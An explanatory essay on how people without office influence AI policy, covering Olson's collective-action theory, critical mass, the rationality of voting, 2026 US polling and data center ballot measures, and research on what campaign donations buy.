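# Collective action and indirect political influence in advocacy for AI safety

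## How can people without office influence AI policy, and why is acting together hard?

AI policy consists of the laws, agency rules and company commitments that govern how firms build and sell artificial intelligence. The few people who make it are legislators and their staff, regulators, and the executives of the companies that develop the largest models. Everyone else can influence it only indirectly, by affecting who holds power or what those people do. They can vote, give money, sign letters, join organisations or put pressure on an employer.

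Elections are the obvious way to influence AI policy, because they change who holds power. A voter who thinks AI rules are too weak can support a candidate who promises stronger ones. In the 2026 US elections, two rival networks of political committees are spending money on this issue, one in favor of stricter rules and the other in favor of lighter ones.

People can also change what those in power want or fear, without replacing them. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, uses the case to argue that AI engineers have political influence that most employees lack, because companies compete for a small supply of them. She adds that such resistance seems to have weakened in recent years.

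People without office can also influence policy by changing what power-holders know. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, reports a Future of Life Institute index in which no AI company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks. If a committee aide puts that result in a briefing, the legislator may ask a different question at the next hearing, even though the aide has moved no votes and threatened nobody. The legislator may also discount the grade because the institute campaigns for stricter rules. In practice the routes of influence overlap. For example, a donation to a losing challenger can still frighten the incumbent.

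The people who use these routes disagree about what the policy should be. AI safety advocates worry about harms that Grey and Segerie sort into misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help build a biological weapon; misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. They ask governments to require companies to publish how they test their models, undergo outside audits, and report serious incidents. Some also want limits on the most dangerous AI development. Opponents fear that only the largest firms can afford to follow a patchwork of state laws, that useful products won't be built, and that the United States will lose ground to China. Many of them want Congress to pass a single, lighter national framework that overrides state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

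Both camps face the same practical difficulty: most people who would gain from the policy they favour do nothing to bring it about.

### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone compels them or offers them something extra. Until the 1960s, most social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person acts on a private one. Olson added that his claim holds even when every member agrees on the goal and on how to reach it. Such a group has a collective-action problem, meaning that it would gain if its members contributed, but each member has reason not to.

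Acting together is hard because the group is trying to get a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. Clean air is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that when one person pollutes less, the difference is too small for anyone to notice, including that person. A law that forces AI companies to test their models has the same structure. If it works, it protects the woman who spent her evenings campaigning for it and her neighbour who never heard of it. The neighbour is a free rider, someone who enjoys a public good without contributing to it.

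"Public" here means public to some group. Olson observed that a tariff is a public good to the industry that wants it, while its removal is a public good to that industry's customers. Similarly, a light national framework for AI is a public good to the people who would benefit from cheaper and better products, who are as scattered as those who would benefit from stricter safety rules.

Olson reasoned that a private lobby would struggle to fund itself by appealing to people's feelings, even if they feel more loyalty to a cause than to a market, because even nations cannot do so. A state can draw on patriotism, shared culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

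He gave three reasons why collective action is harder in larger groups. Each member's share of the benefit is smaller. Any one member, or any handful of members, is less likely to gain enough to justify acting on everybody's behalf. And organising takes more effort, since there are more people to find, persuade and bargain with. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to justify undertaking the whole effort alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. In groups between these extremes, of perhaps a dozen firms, members do notice one another and may or may not reach a bargain.

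### One person and one firm

An invented example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a law would be worth $100 to each of a million people, or $100 million in all, and a campaign to pass it costs $1 million. For the group, the campaign is an excellent investment. Now suppose one of these people is deciding whether to give $50. Assume for simplicity that every dollar adds equally to the chance of success, which rises from zero with no donations to certainty at $1 million. Then $50 raises the chance by 1 in 20,000, and that added chance of gaining $100 is worth half a cent to the donor.

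So the donor pays $50 and gets back half a cent. If enough others give, the donor will have the $100 anyway, and if they do not, the $50 will not save the campaign. Keeping the money is the better choice in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the other 999,999 people.

Next, replace the million people with one firm that has $50 million at stake.

| | One of a million people | A single firm |
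|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | $100 | $50 million |
| Expected return on a $50 gift | half a cent | $2,500 |
| Result of paying for the whole campaign alone | a loss of $999,900 | a gain of $49 million |

The firm can act alone, out of self-interest. Spending $1 million is worthwhile on average if it buys more than a 1-in-50 chance of winning $50 million. Now suppose that winning means defeating the law that the million people want. The public has twice as much at stake in total, but it may still lose because only the firm has a reason to pay.

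Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, retell the story of an industrialist who was willing to give $27,000 in campaign contributions to get a tax change worth $15 million to him. Other people stood to gain $150 million from the same change, but he did not need their money.

Olson used this logic to explain why business has so many lobbies in a country where the majority votes. Most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But he found business weaker on broad national questions, where the business community is itself a latent group. The bodies that claimed to speak for all of it, such as the National Association of Manufacturers, depended on a handful of giant companies and often lost. Both findings apply to AI. Few companies develop the largest models, and each has a lot at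 stake in particular clauses, so we should expect them to lobby hard on those clauses. The many thousands of firms that only use AI have a much weaker reason to organise.

Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union can make membership a condition of employment. In his account, the American Medical Association attracted doctors by helping them in malpractice suits and publishing a journal they needed for their work, and its lobbying power was a by-product. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew along with insurance companies and cooperatives that tended to reserve their benefits for members. Friendship and reputation can also serve as selective incentives, but only among people who know each other, so he thought a large voluntary movement that relied on social pressure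 would have to be a federation of small groups.

Olson's early critics quickly found a flaw in this answer. Somebody has to pay for the insurance scheme or staff the picket line. Oliver and Marwell explain in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001) that providing an incentive is itself a contribution to a public good, so the original problem arises again in getting people to provide it.

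### People who would act if others did

The donor in the example keeps the $50 whatever the others do, but many people who don't take part are different. Suppose an engineer at an AI company objects to a military contract. She would gladly sign an open letter that 500 colleagues had signed, because a letter of that size might work and the company could hardly fire everyone who signed it. She won't sign a letter with ten names. She holds back because she isn't confident that enough colleagues will sign, not because she wants them to do the work for her.

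Game theorists call the engineer's situation an assurance problem. She needs only to believe that enough colleagues will sign, whereas a free rider needs some other incentive, such as a tax, a membership benefit or a guilty conscience, even when others have already contributed. An assurance problem has two stable outcomes: everyone signs or no one does. A group can remain stuck with no one signing even though every member would prefer that everyone signed. A credible count of supporters may be enough to change this, and so may an assurance contract, which is a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it too.

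Which problem a group has depends largely on how contributions turn into results, which economists call the production function. Oliver and colleagues illustrate it with telephone calls about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call gives a 40 per cent chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70 and the third to 80, and each further call adds little. The early callers do nearly all the good, so other residents have little reason to call. In a poor district with no political weight, the first 20 calls give a 1 per cent chance, the next 20 raise it to 10, and 20 more worry city officials enough to raise it to 90. Residents there have little reason to call first, but a strong reason to call once about 40 others have.

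Oliver and Marwell report that the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn later linked these shapes to games. Where returns accelerate, as in the poor district, the group faces an assurance game. Where they slow down, it faces a game of chicken, in which each member holds back hoping somebody else will go first. The prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is best whatever others do, takes up a fairly small part of the range even when each contribution adds the same amount. The straight-line assumption in the $50 example is therefore an important simplification. A campaign for an AI law in a legislature that has never considered the subject may resemble the poor district, with money and effort achieving nothing visible for a long time.

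*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) makes a similar distinction among the problems AI developers face. In coordination problems, such as agreeing on common platforms, each party's interest mostly matches the group's. These are easier to solve than competitive races, in which a developer can gain by acting against everyone else's interest.

### Objections to Olson

Taken literally, the theory implies that large groups of volunteers should hardly exist. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis". It appeared in 1965, during the civil rights movement, which was hard to reconcile with it, and experiments soon cast doubt on it too. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames let high school students pay into a fund that the experimenters doubled and then divided equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. In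 a group of 100, a student who paid in a dollar got back two cents of it. Oliver and Marwell recall that the students gave less than would have been best for the group but far more than economists had predicted. Of all the groups in the series of experiments, only economics graduate students behaved as Olson predicted.

One explanation is that people care about duty, belonging, or others. Olson replied that a guilty conscience is a selective incentive like any other, since it affects only those who fail to contribute. This is consistent, but it comes close to making his theory impossible to refute. Olson knew this, and for that reason he refused to use moral motives to explain any of his own cases. He also argued that even a selfless person would not contribute, because nobody would feel the effect. He compared a selfless person who did contribute to a man trying to hold back a flood with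 a pail.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an effect too small for any one person to notice can still be large in total. In the worked example, a $50 gift is worth half a cent to each of a million people, or $5,000 altogether. Someone who cares about each of the others even a fiftieth as much as about herself has a good reason to give, and she can think so without overrating her own importance.

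Self-interest alone would justify a $50 gift with a 1-in-20,000 effect only if the law were worth at least $1 million to the giver. Suppose somebody values her life at $10 million and believes an AI law would cut her risk of an early death by one percentage point. The law is then worth $100,000 to her, and her $50 returns $5. Fear of catastrophe greatly narrows the gap between the gift and its return, but doesn't close it. In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson allowed for an extreme case in which a tiny share of an incalculably large benefit could justify contributing.

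Olson also conceded that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, whose members speak up for people other than themselves. Much AI safety advocacy fits that description, at least in its members' eyes. So does some of the opposition, which speaks for patients and poor countries that would benefit from faster progress. Olson's theory explains the public's silence and the energy of a company with $50 million at stake much better than it explains committed activists on either side.

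Other critics accept Olson's assumption of self-interest but dispute his claim about group size. Olson defined public goods as those from which nobody can be excluded, and gave little thought to the other half of the usual definition, that one person's use does not diminish the good. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), showed why that half matters. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but a campaign for a law that makes polluters clean up costs about the same whether the law benefits a thousand people or a million. A larger group is also more likely to contain somebody unusually rich or unusually keen. If 1 person in 100 is willing and able to pay for the good alone, a group of 10 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a person. For a group of 100 the chance is about 60 per cent, and a group of 1,000 is almost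 certain to contain one.

Larger groups can even need fewer contributors. The two sociologists imagine computer users who want a $125 program and would pay $5 each on average. If everyone would pay the same amount, it takes 25 people to buy it. If a few would pay much more than the rest, 15 contributors can cover the price in a group of 100, and 7 can do it in a group of 10,000. These contributors are the critical mass, the small minority who make large contributions while most people do little or nothing. In social movements, they mostly give time and energy.

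Oliver and Marwell accept more of Olson's argument than readers sometimes suppose. They agree that collective action almost never consists of tiny gifts from millions of isolated people, but they dispute that it has to. A critical mass can pay for the mailing or organise the march that makes a small contribution easy and pleasant for everyone else, and its members can do so without minding the free riders. Oliver and Marwell think polls that reveal many inactive sympathisers tend to help a cause. But the potential large contributors must know one another or have some way of meeting, and where they are scattered at random nothing happens. Centola (2013) points out that the theory must still explain where the critical mass itself comes from, since nobody has much incentive to join until the action is under way. He attributes to Marwell and Oliver the answer that some people have more motive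 and means than others.

In AI policy, this makes a few wealthy donors and full-time organisers on both sides of the debate more important than the average supporter. The rules on political money determine how much they can do.

### How money enters American elections

US campaign law makes small and large donors use different channels. Donors may give only a few thousand dollars per election directly to a candidate for Congress, with the primary and general election counted separately, and companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds. In a primary, a party's voters choose its candidate. In a safe seat, where the same party nearly always wins in November, the primary often decides who takes office. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so a campaign has fewer people to persuade.

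A donor who wants to spend more can give to a super PAC (political action committee), which may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on elections. It can buy advertisements that praise or attack a candidate, but it cannot give candidates money or coordinate its spending with them, and it must name its donors. Through a super PAC, the firm with $50 million at stake can lawfully pay for a whole campaign alone.

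Donors who prefer privacy can use a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. It may do some election work, as long as this is not its main activity, and it does not have to disclose its donors publicly. It may also give to a super PAC, which then lists the organisation as the donor rather than the people who funded it. Advocates often run the two side by side, with the non-profit lobbying and advertising on issues all year and the super PAC spending at election time. Most other democracies limit election spending far more tightly, so an AI company or a wealthy safety donor in Britain or Canada has no comparable way to spend a large fortune on campaign advertising.

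## Can voting move AI policy?

Voting takes less effort than almost any other political act, but it is hard to explain why anyone would do it to change a result. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs observed that a voter gives up time for a tiny chance of affecting who wins. Like the donor with $50, she has a reason to leave the effort to others. More than half of eligible Americans still vote in presidential elections, a puzzle that political scientists call the paradox of voting.

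In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put the problem into a formula:

*R* = *pB* − *C* + *D*

*B* is what the voter gains if her candidate wins rather than loses, and *p* is the chance that her vote changes the result. *C* is the cost of voting, which is mostly time. *D* is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and *R* is her net reward. If *B* is $100 and *p* is 1 in 54,000, then *pB* is about a fifth of a cent. Her time is worth more than that even if she queues for only ten minutes, so she should stay at home unless *D* is large.

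Duty probably brings many people to the polls. But as an explanation it has the same weakness as the guilty conscience Olson discusses, because a theorist can assume as much of it as needed to match any turnout figure. Duty also doesn't help an advocate, since a citizen can fulfill it by voting for either candidate. Anyone who hopes to change AI policy by voting needs a meaningful *pB*, the probability of casting the deciding vote multiplied by the benefit of the better candidate winning.

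### Voting for other people's sake

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan replied in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that *B* is small only for a voter who cares about nobody else. For a voter who cares about others, *B* is the average benefit per person she expects from the better candidate, multiplied by the number of people affected. In a country with twice the population, her vote is roughly half as likely to be decisive, but twice as many people benefit if it is. The two effects roughly cancel, so a vote in a large election can be worth as much as a vote in a small one. The argument may also explain why turnout does not collapse. When many people stay at home, each vote becomes more likely to decide the result, which gives some nonvoters a reason to vote again.

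In *why it can be rational to vote*, Gelman (2012) considered the chance that a single vote decides control of Congress. He put it at 1 in a million at best in a battleground district, because the district has to tie and its seat has to be the one that gives a party control of a chamber. But if the better party would bring each of 300 million people a benefit worth $50, the total is $15 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of producing that is worth $15,000. Almost all of that value goes to other people, so it is a reason to vote only if the voter cares about them.

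Gelman argues only that voting can be a sensible use of time for someone who cares about others, when the stakes are high and forecasters expect a close race. In the discussion under *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024), he says he doubts that economic rationality is why people vote. Barnett reaches a similar position in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. His two conditions are an average social benefit at least twice the cost of voting and a chance of being decisive of at least one divided by the number of citizens.

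Many elections fail Barnett's test for how likely a single vote is to be decisive. About 15 to 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election, and Gelman notes that the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million, because everyone knows which party will win the state.

A voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If she is 60 per cent sure, and a mistake would do as much harm as a correct choice would do good, her vote is worth a fifth of what it would be worth if she were certain. This matters for AI because supporters and opponents of stricter rules can make the same calculation and both conclude that they have a duty to others to vote.

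### How often one vote decides an election

Suppose 90,000 other people vote in a primary with two candidates, and we know only that the margin is equally likely to be anything up to 30 points, or 27,000 votes, in either direction. Each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, so there are about 27,000 possible margins, and one of them is a tie. If officials settle ties by drawing lots, an extra vote turns an even chance of winning into a certain win, so it changes the result of a tied race half the time. One vote therefore has about a 1 in 54,000 chance of changing the result.

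Some philosophers have arrived at far smaller probabilities. Jason Brennan's *The Ethics of Voting* relied on a formula from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky that treats each voter as a coin with a known bias. In the 90,000-vote primary, fair coins would tie about 1 time in 376. If each coin leans 52 to 48, the chance of a tie falls to roughly 1 in 10³⁴. The model is this sensitive because it assumes we know the lean exactly. No pollster can tell a 50 per cent race from a 52 per cent race with that confidence, and averaging over all the leans in the example brings the chance of a tie back to 1 in 27,000. In *On the probability of being decisive* (Brennan, 2012), Jason Brennan granted that Gelman's statistical estimates might be right and the others wrong, but complained that Gelman had never explained where the others went wrong.

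The philosopher Toby Ord later supplied part of that explanation. He assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. If the peak lies on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any particular winning margin for the underdog. A 90,000-vote contest has about 45,000 such margins, so if the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning, the chance of a tie is at least 10 per cent divided by 45,000, or 1 in 450,000. This rules out astronomically small figures for a contested primary. It does not rule them out for the Californian, because the lower bound is close to zero when the underdog has almost no chance of winning.

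One vote has the same chance of changing the result even if very close counts go to a recount and then to the courts. Gelman made this point in 2004 in answer to another objection, that such disputes mean one vote never decides anything. A reader of his 2024 post recalls Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, in which Al Franken trailed by 215 votes in the first count and finished 312 ahead, out of about 2.8 million. Suppose that any margin within 500 votes leads to a dispute, and that a candidate's chance of winning it rises steadily from zero at 500 votes behind to certainty at 500 ahead. Each extra vote then adds a thousandth to that chance. The count has a 1,000-in-54,000 chance of landing in the disputed range, so one vote's chance of changing the result is a thousandth of that, which is again 1 in 54,000.

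A single vote is much less likely to decide a presidential election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state-by-state forecasts from the week before the 2008 election to estimate that an average American's vote had a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding who became president. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. A vote in the invented primary is more than a thousand times as likely to be decisive as the average presidential vote.

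Low turnout accounts for much of that difference. In a House district of about 760,000 residents, 90,000 primary voters choose the nominee, who in a safe seat usually wins the general election. The candidates also belong to the same party, so the result is harder to predict from party loyalty, and votes decide the winner directly, without an Electoral College.

The 30-point range is still an assumption, and most primaries are not close. The candidate who wrote New York's AI law lost a hard-fought Democratic primary in the state's 12th district in June 2026. Even there, he trailed by 39.1 to 35 per cent with most votes counted, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). That gap would be about 3,700 votes in a 90,000-vote contest.

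A House seat also carries much less power than the presidency. Suppose an AI law would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, and one more supporter in the House would raise its chance of passing by 1 in 1,000. Electing that supporter is then worth $34 million, and a vote with a 1-in-54,000 chance of deciding the race is worth about $630. If the extra supporter raises the law's chance by only 1 in 100,000, the vote is worth about $6. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the case for voting based on AI policy depends much more on how much a single legislator can do than on the odds of a tie.

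### Every issue on one ballot

These calculations assume that the candidates differ on AI and that the voter chooses between them for that reason, but voters can seldom choose on AI alone. A candidate who shares a voter's view of AI may disagree with her on abortion, taxes and immigration. If she cares more about those issues, her opinion on AI has no effect on her vote.

Politicians can safely ignore even a large majority if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. In a district of 100 voters, 80 might want stricter AI rules, but 79 of them would vote the same way whatever the candidates promised on the subject. A candidate who dropped her promise of stricter rules would lose one vote. If a donor rewarded her with advertising that won her two, she would gain a vote overall. The number of voters who would switch depends on the issue's salience, which is how much it affects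 their choice of candidate, as distinct from what they think about it.

Primaries also ease this problem. Candidates from the same party agree on most issues, so a voter who wants stricter or lighter AI rules may be able to choose between them on AI without giving up anything else.

### Opinion and salience in 2026

When pollsters ask about AI directly, Americans strongly favour caution. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters in May. Asked what regulation should put first, 80 per cent chose protecting the public interest and 19 per cent chose promoting innovation. Seventy-seven per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI. Neither result shows how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues, such as the price of petrol.

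From 8 to 12 October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked 1,119 adults how high a priority AI and other issues should be for the next Congress. According to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities*, 80 per cent of registered voters put lowering the cost of living among the highest priorities, and 68 per cent put ending the war with Iran there. AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports that about 40 per cent wanted new AI laws to be a high priority. This put AI roughly level with investigating the Trump administration and ahead of ending military aid to Israel, a strong showing for a technical subject. But respondents could give the top rating to as many issues as they liked, so the 40 per cent can include people who care more about several other issues.

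The most quoted evidence comes from NBC's exit poll on 3 November. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. But Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the question was about "AI and data centers", a broader subject. In the same poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

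CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports, from interviews with thousands of voters, that over half called data centers a major factor, though other issues mattered more. This may not be independent confirmation, since CBS and NBC shared an exit poll in 2024.

By contrast, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said of respondents to the firm's post-election survey that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The same respondents listed AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug makers, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

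The 56 per cent and the 1 per cent can both be right. A voter whose form mentions data centers can call them a major factor, along with inflation, the war and corruption, but choose inflation if she has to pick what drove her vote. The exit poll therefore overstates how many people AI moved, because it prompted them with the subject. Cygnal's figure probably understates it, since an issue that ranks third for many people can still change some of their votes in a close race. The other rankings are closer to Buchanan's position. In a Marquette poll that Free Press Journal cites, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

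Neither question measures how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI, which is what a politician most needs to know. A loyal Democrat who heard her candidate attack data centers all autumn may sincerely call the issue crucial, even though she would have voted for him anyway. CBS News found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and that most Republicans opposed having one in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This evidence suggests that millions of people oppose data centers but did not vote on that basis.

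*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) makes the best case that the issue moved votes. In it, survey researchers report their August poll of a representative sample of 1,000 adults. Of those who opposed a data center in their community, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 per cent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. It is still a correlation from one survey, and it could run the other way, because people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's line on data centers. The article says only that the issue "may have" hurt Republicans.

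### The data center measures

A ballot measure lets voters decide one question separately from other issues. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 results against development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large projects. Six earlier local votes that year also went against data centers.

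By Bonatesta's count, voters approved 27 of the 40 measures, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In the other 13 cases, they rejected something favourable to data centers, such as rezoning land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 40 had no legal force. Some accounts, including the one in Talking Points Memo, instead describe all 40 as limits that voters approved.

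The binding measures passed by wide margins. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports 79 per cent for a ban on large facilities in Sunbury and 87 per cent for restrictions in Perry. In Trenton, where Barry Blankenship had started a resistance group after developers proposed two projects near his home, 80 per cent voted to prohibit data centers above 25 megawatts. The neighbours of a proposed site are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise, because each would bear a noticeable share of the noise and higher bills.

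The record looks stronger than it is for two reasons. Measures tend to reach the ballot in places where a project has already caused a dispute, so these towns do not represent the country. Developers also do not always campaign against the measures. When Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban in June, the measure had no formal opposition because the company behind the local project had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign, Governing reports. National polls still suggest that public opposition to data centers is real. In NBC's exit poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

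These voters objected mostly to local effects. WVXU's reporter heard most about electricity bills, followed by noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy. In the August survey, respondents explained their opposition in their own words, and 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Thirteen per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. None of these complaints concerned a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

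Worries about data centers overlap with worries about AI. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centers, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thinks wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers. Data centers may be the only part of the AI industry that a town can vote on.

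Even so, the measures themselves do little about catastrophic risk. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), many apply only above a power threshold or for a limited time, and state law often protects projects that already have permits. The article also predicts that existing data centers will become more valuable because competitors will find it harder to build new ones. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states, and a company that moves a project has no new duty to test its models.

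Elected officials may still read more into the results than was on the ballot. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, quote Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in Congress, calling the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Brad Carson, who co-leads the pro-regulation network, told them that AI safety itself had resonated with voters. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, was warier and did not want to treat some communities' opposition as a national mandate. If enough legislators believe Carson, the votes will have helped his cause regardless of why people cast them.

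Legislators can also do what voters asked and address their electricity bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that would also protect households from data centers' energy costs. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the companies that build the most advanced models, had 11 co-sponsors. The permitting bill was already under way in September, so the election did not create it. But senators who vote for it can tell angry voters that they have acted on data centers, even if they have not imposed any safety rules on AI developers.

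## What does a campaign donation buy?

A citizen who cares far more about AI than her neighbours do still has only one vote, and she can use it only where she lives. But she can donate to a candidate in any state, and can give more if the race matters more to her.

Her donation might help in several ways. The campaign could spend it on winning votes, and the candidate, if elected, could agree to meet her. Unions and other politicians could endorse him because he has raised a lot and looks likely to win. Politicians elsewhere could see that a position on AI attracts donations, or provokes spending against candidates who hold it, and adjust their own positions. Political scientists have run experiments on votes and meetings. What we know about endorsements comes mainly from campaign professionals, and hardly anyone has measured how much politicians fear having money spent against them.

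### Votes

Campaigns spend much of their money reaching voters through advertisements, post, telephone calls and visits. Researchers can measure the effect by having a campaign contact a random part of its list and then comparing how that group and the rest of the list vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments and added nine new studies with a canvassing organisation. On average, contact did not change which candidate people chose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman guessed from the earlier experiments that contact in the last two months before the election persuades about 1 voter in 800, and they thought the evidence allowed 1 in 175 at most.

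They attribute this mostly to party labels. By autumn, voters have heard the arguments they care about, and most already agree with their own party, so another leaflet gives them little reason to switch. Contact earlier in the year often seems to work, but the effect fades. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassers raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points around the end of August, but none of that gain was left by election day. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, who was running for governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but the gain disappeared within a week.

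Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries, where the candidates share a party label. About six weeks before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, canvassers visited voters. A week later, support for the canvassers' candidate was about 11 points higher among those voters. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still 9 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The 11-point gain was nearly three times the average in other primary experiments, so a typical effect is around 4 points.

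Suppose it costs $10 to reach one voter. Each added vote costs $8,000 if 1 in 800 voters reached changes her mind, but $250 if 1 in 25 does, as the primary average implies. A donor who wants to add votes would therefore do better to look for a contested primary.

Money may still win votes in a general election in other ways. The same canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016. Kalla and Broockman also found signs that persuasion can work when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side spends heavily on finding voters who would object to it. Polls suggest that opposition to AI rules might be such a position, but their studies did not test it. They also had less evidence on television and online advertising, where much of the money in a large race goes. All the primary experiments took place close to election day, so it is unclear how long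 an early gain in a primary would last.

### Meetings

Donors may also hope that officials will listen to them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an earlier experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group that wanted members of the House to co-sponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 members, all from one party, who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. It asked each office for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had previously donated to a campaign. The emails described these visitors as "active political donors" to a random third of the offices and as "concerned constituents" to the rest, but were otherwise identical.

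| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, and chance could easily explain the gap in the bottom row. But donors were more than three times as likely to get a senior official, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1 time in 100. The result for members of Congress themselves is weaker, because it rests on 5 meetings out of 64 for donors and 3 out of 127 for the others.

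Nothing in the emails suggested that the visitors had given to the member they wanted to see. A donation to one campaign may therefore help donors get meetings with other members too, perhaps because those members' staff hope for a donation. But staff may also have assumed that donors know more about policy or speak for other party activists, and the experiment could not separate these explanations. It involved one liberal group and one party, so a delegation of AI researchers or software executives might be received differently.

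The experiment also did not show that meetings change policy. Legislators in the two groups of offices co-sponsored the bill at equal rates, but only nine did so during the study, too few to tell whether meetings had an effect. Senior staff have limited time, so giving donors more access probably leaves less for other people.

### Favours in return

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there is so little money in politics if donations buy policy. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisits his question with later figures. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. By one estimate, $192,000 from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

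If donations earned that much, companies would keep giving until the returns fell. Yet 40 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had no political action committee through which their managers could donate to candidates. Only 4 per cent of the contributions that corporate, union and trade committees made to congressional candidates came near the legal maximum of $10,000.

Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that most donations buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In about three cases out of four, the researchers found no clear effect or found that more money was associated with less support. Ansolabehere and his co-authors then analyzed House members' voting records from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 score for each member. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from company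 committees was associated with at most 2 more points, while a change in the member's party was associated with more than 30.

The money may not have caused even those 2 points. A legislator who already agrees with business will vote for its bills and attract its donations, so votes and donations go together whether or not one causes the other. When the researchers compared each legislator only with their own record in other years, they no longer detected an effect.

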